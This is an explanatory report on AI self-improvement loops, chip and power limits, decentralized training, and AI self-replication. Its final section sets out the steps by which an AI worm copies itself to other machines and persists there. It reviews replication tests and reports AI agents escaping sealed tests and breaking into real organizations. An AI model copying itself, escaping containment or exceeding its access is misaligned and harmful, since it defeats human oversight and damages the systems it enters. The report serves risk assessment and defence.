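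A stronger argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same computing power. Skeptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that the number of these that can be run stays the same. Forethought answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms have kept improving.

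That is good evidence that progress continues when large experiments become scarce, but weaker evidence that scarcity doesn't slow it, because the number of researchers and their budgets grew quickly over the same period. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports the skeptics. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. If so, small experiments would tend to miss the most valuable discoveries.

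Forethought also argues that AI companies have several ways to save compute and need only one of them to work. Researchers could end failing experiments early, design better ones, produce better training data, or improve the tools around a finished model. But the gains from each could run out.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. The range reflects the author's judgment, because nobody has measured σ for AI research well enough to calculate the probability.

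### The time each round takes

Even a company with enough chips for every experiment has to wait for each improvement to reach the next system. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the "generation time". Many growth equations, including the one with r above 1, imply that AI would become infinitely capable at a finite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if every round takes the same time, however large the gains are.

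The equations treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a new model has to be finished before it can help design its successor. If each round takes a fixed time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is always finite. For example, a score that starts at 2 and is squared every three months reaches 65,536 after one year and has 78 digits after two.

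The result is different if the rounds keep getting shorter. The table shows how many months have passed after each number of rounds.

| Rounds completed | Every round takes 3 months | Each round takes half as long as the last | The same, but no round takes less than half a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.99 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 300 | just under 6 | 54 |
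| Infinitely many | never | 6 | never |

If the first round takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before it, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. Even a small fixed gain per round would then add up to infinity. The total time stays finite only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

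Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that training a new leading model takes about three months, and calls this the main delay in improving AI through software. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating example, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months, and the last doubling takes half a month. Only five consecutive three-month training runs fit into those 17 months, so if every improvement required a new model, some runs would have to bring more than one doubling.

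Many improvements don't need a new model. Engineers can fine-tune an existing one or rewrite the tools around it in days, and an agent can change its own instructions in seconds. Ord expects these quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model underneath stays the same. A company can also use better algorithms to shorten training instead of producing a better model. Doubling training efficiency, for example, would let it train the same model in six weeks instead of three months.

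Ord considers it plausible that AI progress would speed up while AI took over more of the research and shortened the rounds, then continue at a much higher but steady rate once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off. Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but not dangerously fast growth. Even if progress became ten times as fast and never accelerated again, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

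### Using AI to get more chips

The discussion so far has treated the number of chips as fixed, but AI could also help increase it. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each would be strong enough to accelerate by itself.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and tools | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
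| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns diminish less. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Doubling research labor alone would lead to fewer, but Forethought thinks it would probably still be more than one. In production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, provided they don't run short of raw materials. Forethought gives a 75 percent chance that the software and chip technology loops combined would accelerate, and a 90 percent chance with the production loop included. These estimates leave out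 human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design immediately. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, has to build a new machine and install it in a factory before the machine can produce anything. Ord counts developing a successor to the current printing technology among the loops that take decades. Faster thinking would shorten the design work, but much of the delay comes from construction and testing.

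Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates another loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company then agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. Renting existing chips is the fastest way to run more copies, but it only moves computing power from one company to another. New chips take perhaps three to six months to begin operating after they are sold, and longer if the supplier first has to build a factory.

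A software loop too weak to accelerate progress by itself can still do so in combination with the economic loops. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the strengths of the loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Their figures for the software loop (a 9 percent gain in research per index point, and 6.5 points per unit of efficiency) give it a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.4. Nobody knows whether they do, because the calculation requires five more quantities, such as how much output rises with AI capability.

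*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and economic loops in one model. In its simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This suggests that hardware could contribute to an explosion before AI fully automates chip factories. The six-year timeline is less convincing, because Ord's objection applies to any model that runs to infinity without including the time each round takes.

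### How fast the supply of chips is growing

For now, the supply of chips is growing mainly through human work and investment, with only modest help from AI. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity, measured in arithmetic, grows 3.4-fold a year. Memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold, but in the long run the slower-growing of the two limits how many copies can run. The number of copies of a given model that the world can run therefore doubles about every seven months. This growth is very fast, but its rate is not increasing, because every doubling takes the same time.

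Many of those copies would serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year, fast enough that the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples annually. By May 2026, the price of renting chips had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Anthropic had reduced its users' quotas at peak hours. The more customers will pay for a chip, the more income a company gives up by using it to run an AI researcher.

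Leading AI companies can for a while increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, Epoch AI calculates that their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their computing power can hardly grow faster than the chip industry's output.

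The next table shows the factor by which hardware alone could multiply the number of copies if the model and software stayed the same. The lower two rows start after a year in which the stock of chips tripled, as it did in 2025. They assume that no chips wear out and that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, the historical rate.

| Growth of the chip supply | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
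|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity keeps growing 3.4-fold a year | 3.4 | 39 | 454 |
| Spending on chips grows 70% a year | 2.5 | 13 | 64 |
| Spending on chips stays the same | 1.9 | 4.5 | 8.8 |

A company that now has enough chips for 10,000 research agents could therefore run about 4.5 million in five years if the current trend continues, but only 88,000 if spending stops growing. The large cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70 percent a year, as in the middle row, but that rate is too low to sustain the recent trend in capacity.

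Money may be the first limit. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and already takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if this spending more than doubled every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

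Electricity could be another limit. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million average American homes, according to Epoch AI. They ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. At that ratio, all the world's AI chips would have used around 20 gigawatts.

OpenAI's figures also imply that each gigawatt supports about a third more computing power every year. Even if that continued, running 454 times as many copies after five years would take about 2,000 gigawatts, as much as about 1.6 billion American homes would use. If the power available to AI only tripled in that time, the same efficiency gains would let the world run about 13 times as many copies.

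## Running and training one AI system across distant computers

If one site can't supply enough electricity, an owner can spread the work over several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run split among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. Other projects pool machines that belong to strangers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development, because a community that trains a model over the internet has no central point of control. Its connections are also much slower than the dedicated fiber-optic cables a company can use to link its sites. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

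What a network of distant computers can do depends on how much data the machines have to exchange. They exchange very little when each runs its own copy of a model, more when several run one copy together, and by far the most when they train a model together.

### A whole copy on every machine

A copy running on its own machine needs the network only to receive its task and send back its text. At 35 tokens per second, it produces roughly 140 bytes of text per second, so one home connection could carry the output of about 50,000 copies. Ten thousand machines in different places can therefore do ten thousand separate jobs as well as they could in one building.

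Memory limits the size of the model an ordinary computer can run. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes can hold a model of 30 billion weights at half a byte per weight, which takes 15 gigabytes and leaves room for the KV cache. Kimi K2.6 takes 500 gigabytes. Ordinary computers can therefore run many copies of a modest model, but they must split a large one among them. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software that chooses whether to run a model on the user's own machine, pass the request to another machine, or split the model over several.

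### One model split over several machines

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. Sixteen machines with 32 gigabytes of memory each could barely hold Kimi K2.6 if each stored a sixteenth of it. The first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last machine produces the next token. The first machine can't start on the token after that until this one is finished.

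Sixteen machines in a row have 15 links between them. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to cross each link, the links add 0.75 seconds to every token, not counting computing time. A single session then gets at most 1.3 tokens per second. The 100,000 tokens that GPT-5 might use on an hour-long software task would take at least 21 hours, compared with 48 minutes at 35 tokens per second.

More bandwidth would hardly speed up text generation, because the messages between machines are small. In a model like Llama 3 70B, each token's intermediate result is a list of 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in two milliseconds. The rest of the delay comes from distance and network equipment. Bandwidth matters more when the model processes its input. A coding agent's 25,000 input tokens produce about 410 megabytes of intermediate results, which take 55 seconds to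 upload at each link, although the machines can send them in pieces and work in parallel.

The chain can serve many sessions at once, because while one machine processes a token from one session, the other 15 can process tokens from others. A hundred sessions would together get up to 133 tokens per second, as long as the machines have enough memory for all the caches. Spreading the model across distant machines therefore reduces total output much less than it reduces the speed of each session. A small model could also draft tokens for the large model to check. If the large model accepted four per pass, each session would run four times as fast.

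*Petals* (2022) introduced a public system of this kind, in which volunteers each load part of a model. *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) explains that Petals looks for the chain of machines that can run all the layers fastest. The project's web page, *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style*, lists speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon 180B. At 6 tokens per second, each token takes about 167 milliseconds, enough time for at most three links of 50 milliseconds each. Those speeds therefore depend on short chains or nearby machines.

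### Why training needs so much communication

In the simplest form of joint training, every machine holds the whole model and trains on different text. After each batch, each machine calculates how to adjust every weight. The machines then average their adjustments so that their copies stay identical. Without this step, each copy would learn from only a fraction of the data. In a data center, chips exchange updates several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

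The updates are as large as the model. For a model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange is 60 gigabytes, or 480 gigabits. Sending that takes 480 seconds at one gigabit per second and more than two hours over a home connection. If each step takes ten seconds to compute, machines on a gigabit link spend 98 percent of their time waiting.

Training larger models over home internet connections is impractical. Epoch AI's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights whose training took about 235,000 updates. Over home connections, each update would take eight days and the whole training about 5,000 years.

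### DiLoCo

The main solution is to exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested a method that works as follows:

1. Every site receives the same starting weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find out how much every weight has changed.
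4. The sites average these changes.
5. An algorithm applies the average to the starting weights, along with part of the movement from earlier rounds, which gave better results than plain averaging.
6. Every site receives the updated weights, and the next round begins.

If the sites in the earlier example exchange updates every 500 steps, the 480-second exchange adds about one second per step. Each step takes ten seconds of computing, so the machines would compute 91 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

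Douillard and colleagues compared results by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Eight sites training a model of 150 million weights reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as much. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

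Adding more sites soon brought little improvement. One site reached 16.23, eight reached 15.02, and 64 reached 14.96, though 64 sites used eight times as much computation as eight. When one site instead took eight times as many steps, it reached 14.72. The extra computation helped more in sequence than in parallel, but training took eight times as long.

These models were tiny. According to later work cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to train an equally good model.

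### Smaller updates and less waiting

Later methods reduce the size of each exchange. Sites can round each number to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. They can also send the model in pieces while training continues. Epoch AI reports that one combination of such methods needs a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

Slow or broken machines also cause delays, because in the original method every site has to wait for the last one to finish. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces part of the exact average with an approximate one that tolerates delays, and tests this on models of up to about a billion weights. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) removed the waiting altogether in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, using a central program that merges updates from whichever sites are ready while the others keep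 training.

Google DeepMind (2026) simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails about once a year, a system of this size has a failure about every half minute. Ordinary training that continues with fewer chips after each failure did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for training split across eight decoupled groups. In tests with models of up to 9 billion weights, the two methods produced models of about the same quality. Google DeepMind also trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. But each site was itself a cluster of tightly linked chips, so these results provide little evidence about networks of home computers.

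### The largest runs over the internet

Three projects have trained fairly large models from scratch over the internet. Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in 2024, Nous Research trained Consilience in 2025, and Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B in March 2026. The table compares them with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on a conventional cluster and released in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

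| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

The scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which tested all four models the same way. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that the run proved such training possible and that the company would now train several models in parallel, with more attention to quality.

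Covenant-72B is the first of these models to match a conventional one of similar size. It used a little over half as much computation as Llama 2 70B, and scored higher on MMLU and slightly lower on most of the other tests. This comparison doesn't show that training over the internet is more efficient, because Covenant's developers had better training text to choose from than Meta had in 2023. Clark (2026) says in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

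The machines in Covenant's network trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time training. INTELLECT-1 reached 82 percent with a much smaller model. Covenant's machines sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes and rounded each to two bits, which made the updates 146 times smaller.

At least 70 participants contributed over the run. Anyone could join, so the project had to guard against useless or dishonest work. A checking program applied some of the submitted updates to the model and measured whether the loss fell. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, since an update copied from another participant would show no extra improvement on the copier's assigned text. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the program accepted updates from 17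 of them and never from more than 20.

Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips. Their connections were probably fast as well. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But at their stated compression an update is about two gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds requires more than four gigabits per second. The figures would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes.

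Pluralis Research has come closer to using home computers by splitting the model during training, so no participant has to hold all of it. The machines exchange the intermediate results of their layers, which Pluralis compresses up to 100-fold. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, describes the software, which has to handle mixed hardware and participants who drop out. Volunteers used it to train a model with 7.5 billion weights. Larger models suit this approach better because doubling the layers' width doubles the communication but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

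### How far these networks could grow

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is in the same range, which is small even among open projects. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on chips donated by a single foundation. That model activates 23 billion weights per token and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B did.

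The computation used in internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for conventional runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. But Covenant used less than twice as much computation as Consilience, the previous record holder, so growth may already be slowing. The developers of the network that trained Covenant plan to train a much bigger model, with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Training it would take about 250 times as much computation as Covenant-72B if the model used all its weights for every token and the developers followed the Chinchilla rule.

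Epoch AI thinks the techniques for saving bandwidth are good enough for much larger runs, and that the harder problem is getting enough chips. It uses two earlier networks as a guide:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would be enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, about 40 times Covenant's and similar to the one behind GPT-4.
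- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, which was still frontier scale in late 2025.

How large a training network can get may depend on whether it earns its participants money, as Bitcoin does, or relies on goodwill, as Folding@home did. Epoch AI concludes that training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

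### Which gains survive slow connections

Running more copies of a finished model is the easiest gain to keep when computers are far apart, and the copies can also help with training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, which copies can do separately, even with weights that are two to five updates out of date. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines on the internet generate attempts at tasks. These machines used four times as much computation as the ones that updated the weights. The company then trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, so its largest reinforcement learning run doesn't show what distant computers can do.

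Searches that test many small programs also work well over slow connections, because each machine can run its own experiment and send only the winning code and its score. For example, 35 agents running Karpathy's autoresearch shared their findings over a peer-to-peer network.

A large model can't reason quickly if it has to be split among distant machines. A research project can still use thousands of slow sessions for independent experiments, but a long argument in which every step depends on the last would take many times longer than in a data center.

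Training a larger successor over slow connections is possible, but so far only well below the frontier. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet bandwidth at 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data center. Even inside a data center, moving data eventually limits training. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with the technology of the time, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10^28 operations. Commenting on Google's results, Data Center Richness expects distant sites to supplement the largest clusters but not replace them. Companies that can afford such clusters have little reason to train on strangers' machines, so Epoch AI expects internet training to remain limited to smaller developers.

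## AI systems that copy themselves across networks

Self-replication is when an AI system installs and starts a working copy of itself on another computer. In the networks described so far, every machine's owner has agreed to take part, but self-replication doesn't require that agreement. A company that starts a thousand copies in its own data center can stop them, but researchers worry about copies nobody has approved, because these could give an AI system more computers without anyone deciding to buy or lend them.

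### Four steps from one machine to the next

To replicate, an AI system has to complete a chain of four steps:

1. Reach a machine. The system rents a computer with money it has obtained, or gets into someone else's without permission.
2. Move the weights. It sends them to the new machine, or has the machine download them from a public site if the model is open-weight.
3. Start the copy. It installs software that suits the machine's chips and operating system, and gets the model to produce output.
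4. Keep it running. The copy has to survive restarts, updates and the owner's attention for long enough to repeat the chain.

Ordinary computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human help, also have to complete these steps. The third step is much harder for a language model because the model needs a lot of memory and software that fits the particular hardware.

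The success rates of the steps multiply. The newsletter Import AI describes a 2026 prototype of an AI worm that succeeded about 80, 53 and 88 percent of the time in its three stages, or about 37 percent for a whole attempt. A low success rate slows a worm but doesn't necessarily stop it. If two attempts in three fail, the worm needs about three times as many attempts.

### How fast a worm can spread

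A worm spreads exponentially at first, then slows down as it runs out of new machines. The logistic equation describes this:

dI/dt = K × I × (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and K is the rate at which each infected machine infects others while nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected. The number of infected machines at first doubles every 0.69/K units of time and stops growing when it reaches N.

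The best-known example of a fast worm is Slammer, which attacked computers running Microsoft database software in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds.

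The Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines. Starting from one machine, the equation gives 133 infected after one minute, about 14,000 after two minutes and 90 percent of the total after 2.75 minutes. The real worm slowed down earlier than the equation predicts. According to ScienceBlog, a single computer with a one-megabit connection could send 300 copies per second, and the worm sent so many copies that it clogged the internet and slowed its own spread.

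### Sending gigabytes instead of bytes

Slammer could spread this quickly because it was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a few sentences. A 15-gigabyte model with 30 billion weights is 40 million times as large. Sending the model, which is 120 gigabits, over a 20-megabit-per-second connection takes 100 minutes.

If each copy sends the weights to one machine at a time, the population can't double faster than every 100 minutes. Going from one machine to 75,000 requires about 16 doublings, so it would take at least 27 hours instead of a few minutes. That is slow for a worm, but it still leaves responders little time. Copies could avoid the delay by having new machines download the weights from a public site, which many machines can do at once.

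Smaller models take less time to send. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes running a model with a billion weights on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The file was 768 megabytes, which would take about five minutes to send at the same speed. But the model was not very reliable. When Saxton let it control three devices, it soon reported switching on a garage light that didn't exist.

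The time a copy needs to think may matter more than the time needed to send it. A model on cheap hardware might produce 0.4 tokens per second. If it needed 100,000 tokens to find a machine and set up a successor there, generating the tokens alone would take almost three days.

### Why each copy needs more than one successor

The logistic equation leaves out removal. Owners replace their devices, companies repair faults, and security teams delete malware. If a copy survives for an average time L, the equation becomes

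dI/dt = K × I × (1 − I/N) − I/L

While vulnerable machines are plentiful, each copy starts R = K × L successors on average before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases. The population of copies grows only if R is above 1, as the table shows for an outbreak that begins with 1,000 copies.

| Successors per copy (R) | Copies in the tenth generation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
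| 0.9 | 349 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 2,594 |
| 2 | about 1 million |

With R at 0.9, the outbreak would die out after producing about 10,000 copies in total. With R at 1.5, the equation predicts that the outbreak would level off once copies were running on a third of the vulnerable machines, because each copy would then find only enough uninfected machines to replace itself.

Slow spread therefore helps defenders a great deal. To stop Slammer by removal alone, defenders would have had to clean the average machine within 12 seconds of infection. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, calls the human response ineffective. If an AI system doubled every three days, each copy would make another about every 4.3 days, and the population would shrink if defenders removed the average copy sooner than that. This seems achievable on a well-run company network, but it may not be on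 a television box that nobody has updated for years.

### From RepliBench to tests of the whole chain

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the steps of self-replication separately. In *RepliBench*, they tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, setting up the copy on new computers, and staying there for a long time.

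The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing the identity checks that companies run on new customers, and their installations were not robust enough to last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. The institute later reported that these abilities were increasing fast, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

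Hardware was another obstacle at the time. In October 2025, Import AI (2025) described a prototype of malware that ran a language model on the infected computer. It worked with some help from its developer, but only on powerful desktop machines and a new class of laptops with AI chips.

By May 2026, the safety group Palisade Research had tested the whole process of self-replication. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the best models' success rate had risen from 6 to 81 percent in a year. The target machines were much easier to break into than most real ones. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said that even moderate monitoring on a company's network could make the results look far less frightening.

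### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic examined whether an AI system could do without powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes in several separate tests.

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model. Together the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day.

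The boxes were all on one local network, but greater distances wouldn't slow them down much. Each token took about 2.6 seconds, and would take about 3.3 seconds if each of the 14 links between the boxes added 50 milliseconds. People had set up the model on the boxes, so this test doesn't show whether an AI could spread to such boxes.

Another test covered the third step of the chain, in which a model with 9 billion weights had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, reports that after a failed attempt, a new session of the same model could start with the previous session's notes. It gives the success rate as 45 percent in the first generation and between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. Access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help the small model, because it couldn't identify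 useful questions to ask.

The last test covered every step on a simplified network. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Anthropic placed an AI worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. According to 量子位, it reached seven in the remaining trial.

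Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the chain in these simplified conditions. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

The machines required no login, so the test left out much of the difficulty of the first step. Saxton notes that Anthropic calls the results an upper bound for this reason and says, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own test software had launched the AI programs, which had been instructed to spread. In his view, the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what its headline suggested.

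According to 量子位, GLM-5.2 spread the worm, but the model it installed on each machine was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The test therefore shows that a capable model can spread a weaker one. For a population of models to sustain itself, the model on each device would also have to be able to spread to other machines, and Anthropic found that models of that size can't yet do so reliably.

Kurtzer's objection about the instructions is a good reason not to conclude that models want to spread, but someone who released an AI worm on purpose would give it the same instructions. The missing login matters more, because it leaves open how often the worm could enter machines with some protection.

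### How hard it would be to stop

METR has analyzed what it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control acquire money and computing power and use them to run more copies of themselves. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down such agents once they were running in hidden clusters. METR still gave lower priority to a separate danger threshold for rogue replication, preferring to measure more general abilities that a rogue population would also need, such as how well a model adapts and works without help.

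Zhou and Freeman reach a similar conclusion about household devices. A population of copies running on them would have no central point that anyone could switch off, though it might take days to double. The copies could also work out how to run on unfamiliar devices, which ordinary malware can't do.

Under the growth equation, removing most of the copies might not be enough. Suppose defenders delete 99.9 percent of them but leave the weaknesses that let them spread. The remaining copies would need about ten doublings to recover, or about a month if their number doubles every three days. Defenders would have to keep removing copies or fix enough devices to bring R below 1.

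Other experts consider the danger more familiar. Bonifacic (2026) calls the threat "less novel than it seems" in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI projects at a business school, told Live Science that Palisade's system was closer to "a worm with a planner attached" than to an expanding mind.

Ordinary malware already runs on the kind of devices that Anthropic tested. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of infected devices under criminal control, had more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm* (Turing, 2026) describes another operation that makes money from infected TV boxes. There were tens of millions of requests for one internet address in its code.

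These cases support both sides. Security companies have experience with such outbreaks, which do not require AI. But millions of devices are poorly protected, and an infection can spread to a very large number of them, so R can clearly exceed 1 for ordinary malware. Whether it could for an AI system depends on how much the system's larger size and slower speed hinder its spread, and how much adapting to each device helps.

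Defenders have several advantages over an AI worm that they lack against a small one:

- A TV box that suddenly sends or receives many gigabytes is easy for an internet provider to notice. The files of even a small model are far larger than most malware.
- A model keeps a device's processor and memory busy, which can make the device slow enough for its owner to notice.
- A model split over 15 boxes needs all its parts. If each box is on and working 95 percent of the time, all 15 are available together only 46 percent of the time, unless other boxes hold spare parts of the model.
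- Basic protection lowers R for every kind of worm. Britain, for example, has banned weak default passwords on connected devices.

None of this helps much if nobody is monitoring the device, and many household devices have no one responsible for them after the sale. Monitoring is much better in companies and data centers, where the powerful computers are.

AI models have already broken into real computers during tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the published accounts don't describe self-replication. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Claude models compromised three organizations after Anthropic failed to seal off a test, and that malware from one of them ran on 15 systems before someone removed it.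 Both incidents are evidence about the first step of the chain on real networks, which Anthropic's later test mostly left out.

### More copies, but not better ones

An AI system that spread to a million devices would be harder to remove, but each copy would have the same weights and abilities as the original. Spreading would contribute to recursive self-improvement only if the new machines provided enough computing power to do useful research or train a better model.

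Household devices provide very little computing power. If a network the size of Kimwolf ran one copy of Gemma 4 on every 15 TV boxes, it would have about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens per second each, they would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. 量子位 gives a higher total of 80,000 and says about 40 H100 chips could match it. By that comparison, one H100 has the output of 50,000 TV boxes. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

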